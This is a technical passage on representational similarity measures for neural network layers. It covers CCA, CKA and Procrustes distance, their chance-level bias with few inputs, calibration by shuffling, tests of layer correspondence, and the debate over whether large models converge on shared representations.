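A milder form of the problem appears before either layer reaches the limit. Two centred layers with $n_1$ and $n_2$ independent neurons span subspaces of a space with $m-1$ dimensions. If the subspaces share $k$ dimensions, together they span $n_1+n_2-k$, which cannot exceed $m-1$. Therefore

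$$k\ge n_1+n_2-(m-1).$$

Every shared dimension gives a canonical correlation of exactly 1. For $X$ and $W$, the formula gives $2+2-3=1$ shared dimension, so the perfect correlation between them was unavoidable.

Chance also produces correlations that are high but not perfect. To measure them, we can shuffle the rows of one activation matrix, which pairs each input's response in one layer with a random input's response in the other. Shuffling removes any real correspondence but leaves each layer's own geometry intact. Averaged over all possible shuffles, mean squared CCA is exactly

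$$\frac{n_{\text{wide}}}{m-1},$$

where $n_{\text{wide}}$ is the number of independent neurons in the wider layer. This follows because $R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}}$ equals $\mathrm{tr}(P_XP_Y)$ divided by the narrower width, where $P_X=Q_XQ_X^\top$ and $P_Y=Q_YQ_Y^\top$. Averaging $P_Y$ over all orderings treats every input alike and spreads its trace evenly over the $m-1$ available dimensions.

The table applies both formulas to two layers of 100 independent neurons.

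| Inputs | Correlations forced to equal 1 | Lowest possible mean CCA | Average mean squared CCA after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 151 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 201 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1,001 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 10,001 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

In the worked example, the chance average is $2/3$. Shuffling the four inputs can only reorder the patterns $a$, $b$ and $c$ and flip their signs, so the plane of $W$ becomes each of the three possible planes equally often. These planes have scores of 1, 0.5 and 0.5 with $X$. The score of 0.5 between $X$ and the original $W$ is below the chance average.

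### Looser alignments need more inputs

The more freedom a measure has to align two layers, the more easily it can fit chance patterns in the sample. An orthogonal alignment of 256 neurons has 32,640 adjustable angles. Full whitening also requires estimating a covariance matrix with 32,896 distinct entries for each layer. A permutation alignment has only a finite number of possible orderings.

Williams and colleagues recomputed the shape distances between the final convolutional layers of two networks trained on CIFAR-10 as they increased the number of inputs per neuron. They compared permutation, orthogonal, partially whitened ($\alpha=0.5$) and fully linear alignments. Distances that allowed looser alignments needed more inputs before they settled.

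The arrangement of a convolutional layer also affected how many images were needed. When every position in every channel counted as a neuron, the orthogonal distance was still rising at 10,000 images, the full test set. The convolutional version, which aligns only the channels, approached its final value with fewer images. Its rows are not independent because neighbouring grid positions depend on overlapping parts of the image, so the number of rows overstates the amount of data.

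With few inputs, the best alignment overfits the sample, and the layers look closer than they are. A distance that rises as more inputs are added is a sign of this overfitting.

### Why sampled Procrustes distances are too small

Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples*, worked out how large this error can be for Procrustes distance. They treat the distance over all possible inputs as the true value. The usual calculation, which they call the plug-in estimate, puts the sample's covariances into the closed formula. In terms of expected responses per input, the true squared distance is

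$$D^2=\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_{XX}+\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_{YY}-2\|\Sigma_{XY}\|_*.$$

The sample versions of the two traces are correct on average and converge quickly as inputs are added. The bias comes from the nuclear norm, because singular values cannot be negative and so sampling errors do not cancel.

This already happens with one neuron per layer. Suppose each neuron responds to every input with $+1$ or $-1$, chosen by an independent coin toss. The true covariance is zero, and the sample covariance is as likely to be positive as negative. But Procrustes alignment can reflect one of the layers, so it uses the absolute value of the sample covariance. This absolute value averages 0.375 with four inputs and still about 0.08 with 100. In wider layers, the alignment has many more chance correlations to fit. The plug-in estimate of the squared distance is therefore too small on average, and the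 error is largest when the layers are unrelated.

For two layers of $n$ neurons with bounded activations, measured on $m$ inputs, Pospisil and colleagues proved an upper limit on the error in $D^2$ per neuron. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the limit is proportional to $n/\sqrt m$. Halving the error at a fixed width takes four times as many inputs. By this bound, keeping the error constant when the width doubles also takes four times as many.

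They then looked for a case that was nearly as bad, and found it in layers of many coin-toss neurons. If $m$ is much larger than $n$ and both are large, the error per neuron is

$$\frac{16}{3\pi}\sqrt{\frac nm}.$$

Doubling the width now requires only twice as many inputs, so the upper bound may overstate the effect of width. Both results depend on $m$ in the same way, so no general guarantee for the plug-in estimate can improve on that dependence.

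The true aligned cosine between these layers is zero, but the formula gives an estimate of about $0.85\sqrt{n/m}$ for $n$ neurons and $m$ inputs. With ten inputs per neuron, the estimate is about 0.27. Bringing it below 0.1 takes about 72 inputs per neuron, or 7,200 inputs for 100 neurons. Layers whose variance lies in a few directions may need fewer.

### Correcting the estimate

To reduce the bias, Pospisil and colleagues avoid taking the singular values of a noisy matrix. They start from the moments

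$$W_p=\mathrm{tr}\big[(\Sigma_{XY}\Sigma_{XY}^\top)^p\big]=\sum_i\lambda_i^p,$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the squared singular values of the true cross-covariance. A single input gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of $\Sigma_{XY}$. Multiplying estimates from different inputs gives an unbiased estimate of the product, because their errors are independent. The moments can therefore be estimated without bias.

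The nuclear norm is the sum of $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$, which is not a moment, so the method approximates the square root with a polynomial:

$$\|\Sigma_{XY}\|_*\approx\sum_{p=0}^{P}\gamma_pW_p.$$

A closer approximation needs higher powers, whose moments are much noisier. The method chooses the coefficients $\gamma_p$ to balance the worst possible approximation error against the variance, which it estimates by resampling the inputs. The user can set a maximum bias, but a lower maximum makes the estimate more variable. The same calculation also gives approximate confidence intervals.

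In simulations, the plug-in estimate was too high when the true similarity was low. The new estimator was close to the true value on average but varied more. Its 95 per cent intervals missed the true value in only 2.3 per cent of simulations, so they were wider than necessary.

Results on real networks depended on the amount of noise. Pospisil and colleagues used recordings from mouse visual cortex to build test cases with known similarity, each with 40 neurons and 400 images. When they compared different neurons responding to different images, the true similarity was 0. The new estimator gave the correct value, while the plug-in estimate was too high. When they compared repeated responses of the same neurons to the same images, the true similarity was 1. The plug-in estimate was then about right, but the new estimate was too low, and its intervals covered nearly the whole range from 0 to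 1.

They then compared different groups of neurons responding to the same images, where the true similarity was unknown. With 400 images, the intervals were again nearly uninformative. With about 2,800, they could place the similarity between roughly 0.25 and 0.75. A single plug-in score would not have shown this uncertainty.

These recordings also required a correction for noise. Each image was shown twice, and a layer's own variance was estimated by multiplying the responses from the two showings. Noise that is independent between showings averages out of this product, whereas squaring a single response would add the noise variance to the estimate. This avoids the earlier problem that a noisy layer is not at distance zero from an independent copy of itself. Like averaging, the correction still does not account for differences in the noise.

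Artificial networks without dropout have no such noise, but they are still subject to sampling bias. Pospisil and colleagues took 100 random neurons from the last hidden layer of each of two ResNet-50 image classifiers and used 432,064 images to establish the true similarity. On small samples, the plug-in estimate was up to about three times too high, and it improved slowly as the sample grew. The new estimator was much closer on average but varied more from sample to sample.

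They also found that the plug-in bias varied with effective dimensionality, a measure of how many directions carry most of a layer's variance:

$$D_{\text{eff}}=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are now the variances along the layer's main directions. Across random groups of neurons, with 50 images per estimate, the correlation between bias and effective dimensionality was $-0.31$. A training method that changes the dimensionality could therefore appear to change similarity when it does not. The negative sign is unlikely to be a general rule, since adding dimensions to the unrelated coin-toss layers makes the bias larger.

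### Calibrating against shuffled inputs

Another approach keeps the original score and asks how high it would be by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* does this by shuffling the inputs of one network, typically 200 times, and recomputing the score each time. It then sets a threshold $\tau$ at about the 95th percentile of the results. For a similarity with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

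$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

A perfect match still scores 1, and any raw score at or below the threshold becomes 0. For example, a raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.44 if the threshold is 0.1, but 0.17 if it is 0.4.

The threshold matters most for comparisons between networks of different sizes. For linear CKA, averaging over all shuffles gives an exact chance level of

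$$\frac{\sqrt{D_{\text{eff}}(X)\,D_{\text{eff}}(Y)}}{m-1},$$

with each $D_{\text{eff}}$ computed from the recorded activations. For $X$ and either candidate in the worked example, this is 0.41, almost twice the CKA of 0.22 between $X$ and $Z$. If a layer's variance is spread evenly, its effective dimensionality is close to its width, so wider layers score higher by chance.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* confirms the effect in simulations of unrelated layers with 128 to 2,048 neurons and 128 to 4,096 inputs. Raw scores rose with the ratio of neurons to inputs, while calibrated scores stayed at zero. For linear CKA, calibration closely matched a bias correction that others had derived mathematically, and calibration can be applied to other measures without a new derivation for each.

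Many studies compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score. Depth also inflates this score, because deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare. Two networks of 12 layers have 144 pairs, and two of 48 layers have 2,304. Calibrating each pair separately does not correct for this. Researchers can correct for it by repeatedly applying the same shuffle to every layer of one network, recomputing the scores for all pairs, and recording the highest. They then compare the reported maximum with the maxima from the shuffled data.

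Calibration cannot fix a measure when the width theorem applies, because shuffling does not change the score. If a layer has $m-1$ independent neurons, its mean CCA is 1 before shuffling and after every shuffle.

### Do large models converge?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even if some networks process images and others text. Part of the evidence was that similarity between vision and language models increased with the language models' capability. More capable models also tend to be wider and deeper, so the similarity scores expected by chance would rise as well.

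*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* repeats the comparison with calibrated scores. It uses 1,024 image-text pairs and 204 model pairs, drawn from three families of language models and five families of vision models. The ratio of dimensions to inputs ranges from 0.19 to 8. The table gives the correlation between each similarity score and the ranking of the language models by capability.

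| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The last measure finds each input's ten nearest neighbours in both networks and counts how many the two sets share. Its chance level is $10/1{,}023$, or about 1 per cent, regardless of layer width. SVCCA, linear CKA and Procrustes all lost their apparent trends. A version of CKA that responds mainly to small distances showed no alignment after calibration, so the networks matched in which inputs were close together but not in how close they were. Video encoders compared with the same language models gave a similar result, although the trend in shared neighbours appeared only with the larger encoders.

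The paper therefore proposes a weaker claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on local neighbourhoods rather than on a common global geometry. The evidence for shared neighbourhoods is strong in this collection, because the trend barely changes under calibration. The evidence against global convergence is less secure, because correlations of 0.45 and 0.39 are much weaker than before but not zero, and with up to eight dimensions per input a real trend may be hard to distinguish from chance. Repeating the comparison with many more inputs would be a better test than any correction to the existing scores.

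### Practical checks

Testing on held-out inputs shows how much of a match comes from overfitting. For Procrustes distance, a researcher can find the best rotation on one set of inputs and apply it unchanged to another. On average, the squared distance is too small on the fitted inputs and too large on the held-out inputs, because a rotation learned from a sample is rarely the best one for the whole population. Apart from small errors in the column means, the true value lies between these two averages, so a wide gap between them means the sample is too small. Related inputs should stay on the same side of the split, because the test is too easy if neighbouring frames of a film clip appear in both sets.

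A shuffled baseline takes little extra code and works for any measure. If each image supplies many rows, as with convolutional layers, shuffling single rows instead of whole images makes the baseline too low. The baseline is informative only with enough inputs. With the four inputs of the worked example, 4 of the 24 possible orderings change at most the signs of some patterns. Shuffling an exact copy of $X$ would therefore leave its score unchanged at least one time in six under any measure that ignores reflections (one time in three for CCA), so even a perfect match could never pass a 5 per cent test.

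A score above the baseline shows only that two layers respond to something in common. Two untrained networks can score above it if both retain the brightness of an image, so a study of what networks learn also needs untrained networks for comparison.

The quickest check is the ratio of inputs to neurons, which researchers can calculate before running anything. For CCA and for the predicting layer in regression, only independent neurons count toward this ratio. Even with ten inputs per independent neuron, mean squared CCA between layers of equal width has a chance level of about 0.1. Reducing both layers to fewer directions raises the ratio but discards the information in the other directions. For linear CKA, effective dimensionality is a better guide than width. Researchers can test whether the ratio is high enough for their layers by recomputing the score on half of the inputs. If the score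 changes noticeably, the ratio is too low.

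## Which layers correspond under each measure

When two trained networks share a design, a natural guess is that layers at the same depth correspond. Kornblith and colleagues used this guess to test similarity measures. They trained ten networks of one design from different random starts and, for each layer of each network, found the most similar layer in every other network. A match counts as correct if the two layers are at the same depth, and a measure's score is the percentage of correct matches.

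The test assumes that depth fixes the right answer, which is more plausible for some networks than for others.

### Two kinds of network, two rankings

The best-known results come from small convolutional networks with ten layers, trained on CIFAR-10. If the output layer is excluded, each layer has nine possible matches, so random guessing would be right about 11 per cent of the time.

The paper's appendix repeats the test on the encoders of the ten translation Transformers described earlier. Each encoder has 12 sublayers, so random guessing would be right about 8 per cent of the time. A sublayer works in four steps: it standardises the activations for each token (a word or piece of a word), multiplies every neuron by its own learned constant, applies either attention or a small feed-forward network, and adds the result to the sublayer's input (the residual connection). The table gives the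 percentage of correct matches for activations recorded after each step.

| Measure | Convolutional networks | Transformer, after standardising | After scaling | After attention or feed-forward | After residual connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1.4 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 94.9 | 90.9 |
| Mean squared CCA | 10.6 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| SVCCA, 99 per cent threshold | 9.9 | 78.2 | 83.0 | 89.5 | 75.9 |
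| PWCCA, both orders added | 11.1 | 88.5 | 88.9 | 96.1 | 87.0 |
| Linear regression, both orders added | 45.4 | 78.1 | 83.7 | 76.0 | 36.9 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 78.6 | 95.6 | 86.0 | 73.6 |
| Gaussian CKA | 99.1 | 92.3 | 96.5 | 89.1 | 98.1 |

Gaussian CKA replaces the dot product between two inputs with $\exp(-d^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $d$ is the distance between them. In this row, $\sigma$ is 0.4 times the median distance.

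Linear CKA almost always finds the corresponding layer in the convolutional networks, while the CCA family does no better than guessing. In the Transformers, every measure does much better than guessing, and PWCCA and mean squared CCA beat linear CKA at three of the four recording points. CCA can therefore find corresponding layers, despite its results on the convolutional networks.

### Why the ranking reversed

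Mean CCA identified the corresponding layer in the convolutional networks far less often than random guessing would. Guessing would be right about 11 per cent of the time, so mean CCA must have been biased towards the wrong layers.

Layer width is a likely cause. The first two layers of these networks have 16 channels on a 32 by 32 grid, or 16,384 responses per image, while a later layer has 64 channels on an 8 by 8 grid, or 4,096. If each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images is one row and all the neurons are independent, the chance level of mean squared CCA is 0.33 for any comparison involving one of the first two layers, but only 0.08 between two of the narrower layers. A later layer can therefore look more similar to an unrelated early layer than to its real counterpart.

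The Transformer sublayers all have the same width, so no candidate has an advantage from being wider. The 3,000 test sentences also gave 75,804 tokens, so there were far more inputs per neuron. Even with 1,000 neurons per sublayer, the chance level would be about 0.013.

Width may explain why CCA did so much better on the Transformers, but not why linear CKA did worse. Comparing mean squared CCA with linear regression helps explain the second result. After the residual connection, mean squared CCA scored 95.2 per cent and linear regression scored 36.9 per cent. For layers of equal width, the two formulas differ only in that mean squared CCA whitens the predicted layer first, so weighting directions by their variance must account for most of the 58-point gap.

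The residual connection may explain why variance is misleading here. Each sublayer adds its result to its input and passes on the sum, so neighbouring sublayers share most of their content. If a few strong directions run through the whole encoder, a measure that depends mainly on those directions will give all the sublayers high similarity scores. The small additions that distinguish one sublayer from the next have little effect on CKA, but CCA weights them as heavily as the strong directions.

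The worked example showed the same error on a small scale, where linear CKA gave $W=[3a,c]$ a higher similarity to $X=[3a,b]$ than it gave $[3a,2b]$. If $[3a,2b]$ were the true counterpart of $X$ and $W$ the next layer of the same network, CKA would match $X$ to $W$, while mean CCA and Procrustes distance would match it to $[3a,2b]$.

A single direction can dominate CKA. In *Geometric Stability*, Raju (2026) deleted the leading principal component of a representation, and its CKA with the original fell to 0.27. For a single centred layer, that component would have supplied about 93 per cent of the sum of squared variances on which CKA depends. Raju was not matching layers, so the result supports this explanation but does not show that one direction dominated CKA in the 2019 Transformers.

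The Gaussian version of CKA supports the same explanation. Its kernel gives all distant pairs of inputs a similarity near zero, which limits the influence of the largest distances. After the residual connection it found 98.1 per cent of the partners, so the arrangement of the inputs contained enough information to tell the sublayers apart. But the result depends on $\sigma$, and a researcher who doesn't already know which layers correspond has no obvious way to choose it. The score was 76.2 per cent when $\sigma$ was 0.2 times the median distance, and 90.0 per cent when it was 0.8 times.

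### The effect of scaling each neuron

The second step of a sublayer is scaling by learned constants. If none of these is zero, the scaling is an invertible linear map and leaves the layer's readouts unchanged, so the two CCA scores in the table are identical before and after it. SVCCA rises by about 5 points because scaling can change which directions pass its threshold, and PWCCA rises by 0.4 because scaling changes its weights. Linear CKA rises by 17 points and overtakes all the other scores.

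The learned constants therefore help to identify a sublayer, but CCA ignores them by design. Two steps later, after the residual connection, variance makes identification harder. Both results come from the same ten networks, so even within one architecture, the best measure depends on where one records the activations.

### When depth does not fix the answer

Kornblith and colleagues also built networks in which the assumption behind the matching test is doubtful, by repeating the layers of a convolutional network two, four or eight times. Doubling the depth raised average accuracy from 93.9 to 94.8 per cent, but repeating the layers eight times lowered it to 91.3 per cent.

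In the deepest version, more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one under linear CKA. Simple classifiers trained on each layer also suggested that the later layers added little, since they stopped improving less than halfway through the network. This check doesn't rely on any similarity measure, though the later layers could still differ in ways that don't help a simple classifier.

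For a network like this, requiring each layer to match the one at the same depth is too strict. Suppose 34 of 65 hidden layers were interchangeable. A perfect measure would match the other 31 correctly and choose among the 34 at random, getting about one of them right. It would score 49 per cent, and the shortfall would come from the network rather than the measure.

Residual networks raise a different problem, because a layer can be less like its immediate neighbour than like a layer several steps away. Kornblith and colleagues found a grid pattern of similarity in a 62-layer residual network. Activations recorded just after residual connections resembled each other, but not the activations inside the blocks. The layer at the same depth in another network is still a reasonable answer, because it has the same position within its block. But the next block's output may match nearly as well,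 and choosing it counts as no better in the test than choosing a layer at the far end of the network.

When two networks have different designs, we can't use depth to determine which layers should correspond. Linear CKA between shallow and deep networks suggested that the added layers fit between the existing ones, while the other measures showed no clear correspondence between a plain network and a residual one. The CKA result is plausible, but there is no other evidence that it is correct.

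Passing the test also does not show that training produced the correspondence. Even before training, layers at the same depth have the same width, grid size and number of preceding operations. A measure could match layers because of those features, so a study of learned correspondence should run the same test on untrained networks.

### Later tests of layer order

The 2019 comparison did not include Procrustes distance, but a later benchmark, *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), includes it and the angular shape metric. *ReSi* tested 24 measures on networks for images, text and graphs (data made of linked items, such as papers that cite one another).

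The test of layer order compares layers within a single network. For layers $i\le j<k\le l$, the outer pair $i$ and $l$ should be no more similar than the inner pair $j$ and $k$. A second measure is the rank correlation between similarity and closeness in depth. A value of 1 means that similarity always falls as layers get further apart, and 0 means no relation. The table gives this correlation for GraphSAGE, a graph network; the language models BERT and SmolLM2; and the convolutional image classifiers VGG19 and ResNet18, the second of which has residual connections.

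| Measure | GraphSAGE | BERT | SmolLM2 | VGG19 | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| SVCCA | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Normalised Procrustes | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| Permutation distance | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Linear CKA | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

The angular shape metric scores nearly the same as normalised Procrustes distance throughout the benchmark, as expected. Keeping the overall size of the activations makes a larger difference, lowering the Procrustes score on VGG19 from 0.99 to 0.67.

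PWCCA is excellent on Transformers and poor on several convolutional networks, the same split as in 2019. GraphSAGE is not a Transformer, yet PWCCA ordered its layers perfectly. This fits the explanation from layer width, since GraphSAGE's hidden layers all have 256 neurons and the test used 10,000 inputs. But width cannot fully explain the results, because PWCCA scored 1.00 on ResNet101, a deeper relative of ResNet18 that also widens towards its output.

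In the convolutional results, the measures were not all computed on the same matrices, so some of the difference between two measures may come from how the activations were flattened. Klabunde and colleagues normally treated each position in each channel as a neuron. For measures that need more inputs than neurons, or that would take too long, they instead gave each position its own row and kept one row in every 49, an arrangement they call suboptimal.

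PWCCA satisfied the ordering rule every time for SmolLM2 on SST2, a dataset of movie-review sentences, but this result is probably uninformative. The rank correlation was undefined. The standard SST2 validation set has 872 sentences, and each SmolLM2 layer has 2,048 neurons. With fewer inputs than neurons, every pair of layers can reach a PWCCA of 1, and a tie counts as satisfying the rule. The figure of 0.93 in the table comes from a larger dataset.

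Not every network showed a clear order. On ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100, the correlation was 0.22 for Procrustes and 0.07 for linear CKA. The measures may have failed, or similarity may not fall steadily with depth in that network. Klabunde and colleagues recorded activations only after complete residual blocks, to avoid connections that bypass the recording point. This doesn't guarantee that each block moves the representation further from where it began.

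Across the benchmark's six tests, most of which concern how networks behave or were trained, no measure ranked first in every domain. Linear CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Normalised Procrustes distance was more consistent, ranking in the top half for all three. Judged on layer order alone, it is a safer choice than PWCCA when one measure must be used on many network designs, though linear CKA does better on the residual networks in the ImageNet test.

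### Recent language models

Studies of larger language models mostly use CKA and rarely run the full matching test. *Beyond Neural Incompatibility* (2025) compares Llama 2 chat models of different sizes on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The most similar pairs of layers fall almost along a diagonal from input to output, as they would if the larger model passed through the same stages as the smaller one. Chance similarity is an unlikely explanation, because too few inputs would raise the scores of layers with many active directions at any depth, which would not by itself produce a diagonal.

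*Logic Before Language* (2026) looks at random starts instead, training each of several models three times on 10 billion tokens and computing CKA between all pairs of layers within each finished model. The CKA maps are almost the same from run to run, with an average correlation above 0.99. The runs may not have been fully independent, because the models started with most of their weights from an earlier stage of training.

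Two networks can also have similar maps without having similar layers. For example, one network could have layers $X=[3a,b]$ and $W=[3a,c]$, and another could have layers $Z=[a,3b]$ and $[c,3b]$. Linear CKA between the two layers is 0.99 within each network, so the maps are identical, but no pair of layers from different networks scores above 0.22. The high correlation in the language models shows that the relations between layers recur, but layers would have to be compared across runs to tell whether the layers themselves recur.

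*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares the middle layers of Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, two models with different designs. The layers' Procrustes similarity was 0.11 to 0.12 after training but 0.95 with random weights. CKA was also higher for the untrained layers.

Untrained layers may match more closely than trained ones because each untrained network places all the inputs at about the same distance from one another. Any two such layers have nearly the same shape, even if neither has learned anything, so the closer match is probably not a meaningful correspondence that training destroyed. In the worked example, the layer $[a,b,c]$ places the four inputs at exactly equal distances, forming a regular tetrahedron. Shuffling the inputs would not change the score between two tetrahedra, so calibrating against shuffled inputs would expose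 this kind of match.

### The choice between $Z$ and $W$

The table lists the scores for the original question of whether $Z=[a,3b]$ or $W=[3a,c]$ corresponds to $X=[3a,b]$. Higher similarities and smaller distances or angles mean a closer match.

| Measure | $X$ and $Z$ | $X$ and $W$ | Closer match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1 | 0.5 | $Z$ |
| Mean squared CCA | 1 | 0.5 | $Z$ |
| SVCCA, 99 per cent threshold | 1 | 0.5 | $Z$ |
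| SVCCA, 85 per cent threshold | 0 | 1 | $W$ |
| PWCCA | 1 | 0.75 | $Z$ |
| Linear regression | 1 | 0.9 | $Z$ |
| Angular shape metric, full whitening | 0° | 60° | $Z$ |
| Angular shape metric, half whitening | 43.6° | 32.3° | $W$ |
| Angular Procrustes distance | 53.1° | 25.8° | $W$ |
| Procrustes distance | 5.7 | 2.8 | $W$ |
| Permutation distance | 5.7 | 2.8 | $W$ |
| Linear CKA | 0.22 | 0.99 | $W$ |

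The corresponding layer is $Z$ under mean CCA and $W$ under Procrustes distance. Counting how many measures give each result would not determine which layer is the right match, because many of the measures are closely related and agree for the same reason.

Every measure that ranks $Z$ above $W$ gives $Z$ a perfect score, because $Z$ is an invertible linear map of $X$. $Z$ is the right match for $X$ if correspondence means that a later layer could compute the same weighted sums from $X$ or $Z$. If it means that the strongest distinction between inputs is the same and most distances between inputs are similar, the right match is $W$, although $W$ retains no information about the time of day.

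Neither definition did better in all the matching tests. Measures that respond to variance did better on the 2019 convolutional networks, and measures that ignore it did better on the Transformers after the residual connection. The three activation matrices alone are not enough to choose between the definitions, but if $X$ came from a real network, the network's design and where the activations were recorded would be relevant evidence.

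### Do models converge in structure or in distances?

The measures also disagree on the larger question of whether capable models come to represent the world in the same way. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* concluded from calibrated scores that these models converge locally, as measured by shared nearest neighbours, but not globally, as measured by CKA or Procrustes similarity.

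*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison changes two things at once. Counting shared neighbours is local and ignores how far away the neighbours are, while CKA and Procrustes are global and depend on numerical distances or similarities. The contrast might therefore be between local and global structure, or between which inputs are related and how far apart they are.

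To separate the two, they needed a global measure that ignores distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of $m-1$ links that connects all $m$ inputs. Their score, skeleton overlap, is the share of links that two layers' trees have in common.

They then made both the local and the global score sensitive to distance. A neighbour or link that two layers share no longer counts as 1, but as

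$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log \tilde d_X-\log \tilde d_Y|}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\tilde d_X$ and $\tilde d_Y$ are its lengths in the two layers, each divided by the 90th percentile of that layer's distances. A smaller $\tau$ demands closer agreement.

In the worked example, the tree for $X$ links the two cats, links the two trucks, and has one longer link between a cat and a truck at the same time of day. The tree for $Z$ links the two day inputs, links the two night inputs, and has one longer link between two objects of the same kind. The two trees share two of their three links, regardless of how ties are broken. The trees for $X$ and $W$ also share two links, the one between the cats and the one between the trucks. Skeleton overlap with $X$ is therefore 0.67 for both $Z$ and $W$, so it does not distinguish between them.

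Comparing the lengths of the shared links breaks the tie between $W$ and $Z$. The links that $X$ and $W$ share have the same length in both layers, so the score for $W$ stays at 0.67. The links that $X$ and $Z$ share are three times as long in one layer as in the other, so at $\tau=1$ each counts as 1/3 and the score for $Z$ falls to 0.22.

You et al. applied the four scores, with calibration, to pairs of vision and language models. Agreement about which inputs are related generally grew with model capability at both scales, so the convergence was not only local. When the scores required distances to match more closely, they were lower and rose less with capability at both scales. The two scales differed mainly under the strictest requirements. The pattern was the same for video and text models, and when You et al. replaced ordinary distances with estimates of distance along the surface that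 the activations form.

The finding about global structure is stronger than the one about distances, which depends on the strictness setting $\tau$. Skeleton overlap has no such setting. Lowering $\tau$ can never raise a score before calibration, and a low enough value reduces every imperfect match to almost nothing, which flattens any trend. At the middle setting of 0.01, a link whose lengths differ by 5 per cent keeps less than 1 per cent of its weight. At the strictest setting of 0.0001, a difference of 0.1 per cent removes practically all of it. Models could therefore agree about distances to within a few per cent and still appear not to converge.

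For each pair of models, You and colleagues report the highest score over all pairs of layers, as earlier studies of the hypothesis did. Two measures can reach their maximum at different depths, so their scores may describe different layers. Conflicting results about whether two models converge may therefore be partly due to differences in which layers correspond under each measure.

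## Whether similar layers do similar work

Researchers often take a high similarity score as a sign that two layers do the same job, which can mean any of three things. A simple readout may be able to recover the same information about an input from either layer. The layers' networks may give the same answers and make the same mistakes. Or the layers may be interchangeable, so that one network still works with the other's layer in place of its own.

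These can differ even in the worked example. $X=[3a,b]$ and $Z=[a,3b]$ hold the same decodable information, while $W=[3a,c]$ lacks the time of day. If a network only has to tell cats from trucks, it can do so perfectly with any of the three layers. $W$ is a better direct substitute for $X$ than $Z$ is, because a next-layer neuron that computes $3a+b$ from $X$ would compute $3a+c$ from $W$ but $a+3b$ from $Z$.

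### Sensitivity and specificity

In 2021, Ding and colleagues proposed judging similarity measures the way statisticians judge tests. A good measure is sensitive, meaning it responds to changes that affect what a layer can do, and specific, meaning it is unaffected by other changes. They began with one informal check of each property.

A test of specificity compared BERT language models that differed only in their random starts. Such models make very similar predictions, so their corresponding layers should be close. By PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was farther from layer 7 of another than from any layer of its own model, so changing the random start increased the distance more than a large change in depth did. CKA did better, placing layer 7 of the other model closer than layers 4 and 10 of the same model. Procrustes distance made this distinction only for layers four or five steps apart.

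The sensitivity check was the deletion of low-variance directions described earlier, and here the order was reversed. The PWCCA distance exceeded the distance between random starts once about 55 per cent of the directions had gone, when a simple sentiment classifier had dropped only from 80 to 75 per cent accuracy. By the time Procrustes distance reached that point, the classifier was down to 70 per cent, and for CKA it was lower still. (A CCA-based distance can detect deletion only if it counts each missing direction as a correlation of zero. Dividing by the narrower layer's width would leave the distance at zero.)

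To quantify these intuitions, Ding and colleagues collected sets of layers and gave each layer a functional score $f$. In some sets, $f$ was the accuracy of a probe, a simple classifier trained on that layer's activations. In others, it was the whole network's accuracy on unusual test data. They took the layer $A$ with the highest $f$ as a reference and computed the rank correlation between $d(A,B)$ and $|f(A)-f(B)|$ across all layers $B$ in the set. The table gives these correlations, or their average where they ran the test on several layers.

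| What varied | Functional score | Procrustes | Linear CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: random start, depth | Probe: does a sentence answer a question? | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| BERT: random start, depth | Probe: sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| BERT: random start, deleted directions | Probe: sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| BERT: random start of fine-tuning | Accuracy on HANS | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
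| Smaller BERT: both random starts | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Smaller BERT: both random starts | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| ResNet-14: random start, depth | Probe: 100 classes of photograph | 0.49 | 0.51 | – |
| ResNet-14: random start, depth | Probe: house numbers | 0.36 | 0.37 | – |
| ResNet-14: random start | Accuracy on corrupted photographs | 0.06 | 0.06 | – |

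The image networks have no PWCCA scores because their layers had more neurons than there were inputs. CKA is slightly ahead where depth varies, and PWCCA is slightly ahead where directions are missing or fine-tuning varies. Procrustes distance, a classical measure that is often overlooked, is close to the best in nearly every row, and Ding and colleagues concluded that it was the most consistent. They presented the rows where every measure did badly as a challenge for future work.

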